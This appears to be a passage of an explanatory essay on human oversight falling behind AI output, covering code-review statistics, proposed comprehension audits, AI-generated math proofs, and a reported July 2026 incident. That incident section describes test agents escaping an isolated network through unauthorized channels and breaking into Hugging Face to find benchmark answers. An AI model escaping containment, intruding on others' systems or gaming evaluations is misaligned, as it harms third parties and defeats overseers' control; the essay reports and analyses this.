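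*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a "2×" mandate in June 2025 for engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written, up from almost none before the mandate.

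The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise would have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they began using AI, and with coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI alone multiplied monthly pull requests by about 1.5. They found no sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

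The number of code reviewers grew 1.5 times while the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The shares below are of all pull requests.

| | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

So human review became shallower by the available measures. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading and to have approved the extra work without it. But a reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, and the records can't show what a reviewer understood. AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of the same size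 by the same author in the same month, so the shallower review reflects the volume of work more than any special leniency towards AI.

Quality did not visibly suffer. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests as a whole, 2.6 times against 1.8, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

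The measures are still too weak to show that the company lost nothing by replacing one check with another, as a defender of tested results might claim. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, so if people notice half the share of faults they used to, twice as many faults will produce the same number of reverts. The measure of follow-up fixes covers only 14 days. He and colleagues rule out a sudden drop in quality but not slower damage, and they point out that researchers have only begun to evaluate the AI reviewers that took over. The company relied on those reviewers before it had a public record of their accuracy, whereas structural biologists had CASP's results before they could use AlphaFold.

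There were also no matches in which AI had beaten the company's programmers. Chess players deferred to engines because engines were plainly stronger, but people at the company read less because more code arrived. Even if judging work is easier than producing it, as Christiano argues against Yudkowsky, it takes time, and agents can produce more code than people have time to review, including code that any competent reviewer could follow.

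### What AI developers report about themselves

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build AI agents, that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. The figures are self-reported by companies that sell the tools, and they don't measure how closely people read the code. Anthropic also says that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development work. Under Anthropic's definition, a person supervises, corrects and approves that work but doesn't have to understand it.

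Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as roon said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two employees are too few to generalize from, but if they are typical, OpenAI's employees gave up most code reading much faster than chess players came to depend on engines.

Outsiders can check how people review code in public projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined code from 224 organisations that publish AI software, between early 2024 and mid-2026. People went on reviewing about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of their early-2024 level for those pull requests, and to 36 per cent for pull requests that showed AI use. The fall where there was no trace of AI suggests either that reviewers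 were overstretched in general or that much AI use left no trace. For accounts that submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to under 30, or to about 40 counting only projects active throughout. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got such pull requests approved faster than core members did.

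Bodkin and colleagues want to restore a checkability requirement by sampling. Independent auditors would pick pieces of work and question the people responsible, who would have to explain the design and results without help from AI. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no expert can. A failed audit would halt any release that depends on the work. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits would find at least one failure with a probability of

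1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 99 per cent

but if 5 per cent would fail, the same confidence takes 90 audits. No company has tried the scheme. It resembles what biologists do when they measure a few proteins and trust AlphaFold on the rest, except that auditors would be testing the people. A team could understand its work perfectly and still be wrong about it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Code reviewers at least look at what an agent has produced, but in a July 2026 incident the problem was what agents did while working. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models inside a network meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models, which were running with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorized channels, got online and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

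Fortune (2026) reported soon afterwards that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass a benchmark called ExploitGym. The testers had tried to prevent the methods the agents used. Scores depend on whether an answer is right, so an answer copied from someone else's server would presumably have earned the same mark as one the agent had worked out.

Chess and Go have no equivalent, because an engine can only choose among legal moves, and the player never has to ask how it got its result. The break-in supports the sceptics on this point. A Go engine produces only moves, so years of good results are evidence about everything it does, but people can see an agent's good results without having examined most of its behaviour.

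CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Knight Capital's staff had also failed to act on warnings. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

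One incident isn't enough to tell how often agents behave this way. The test required hacking, and OpenAI had loosened the models' safeguards to run it, so an agent that books travel or edits code under normal safeguards may be far less likely to break out. Outside knowledge of the incident is also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the weeks when the behaviour developed.

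### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Mathematicians also face large amounts of machine output, but they use a stronger check. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. A reader who trusts the checking program doesn't need to follow the argument, much as a chess player can rely on an endgame tablebase without understanding its moves. But the reader still needs to make sure that the formal statement means what the paper claims.

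On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had set the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more.

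Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but the true error rate could be much higher, because experts had hardly begun reading. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries about the proofs without a Lean version, and wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The number of failures doesn't matter for a proof that Lean has checked, though it does for a backtest. It also matters for an unchecked manuscript, because it helps a reader judge how often the model gets things right.

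Checking also fell behind output here. In August, OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. Two months later it released more than 70 times as many manuscripts and called them raw research data. The time needed for checking may not have been the main obstacle. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and checking the solution took another 17.

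A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of that proof doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two. But a mathematician who studied the paper and relied on the Lean certificate would have been trusting a check of something other than the paper's proof.

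Lean also doesn't examine how anyone arrived at a proof. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. Infobae says the company denies this. The proof would pass Lean's check whichever side is right. Machine-checked proof could therefore replace reviewing an agent's reasons only where someone can state beforehand exactly what a correct outcome is. That may be possible for a program that sorts a list, but not for a request to improve customer support. Machine-checked proof also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

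Mathematicians are adopting AI at least as fast as Go players adopted engines. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April, though some authors may just have become more willing to admit it. Many mathematicians still want to understand the results. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't follow the AI's paper on one of his favourite problems.

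On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists and has not published it. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians complain that this secrecy makes errors more likely, since nobody outside the committee can look for them. The committee says that before releasing the proof it "would like to be convinced that it is correct".
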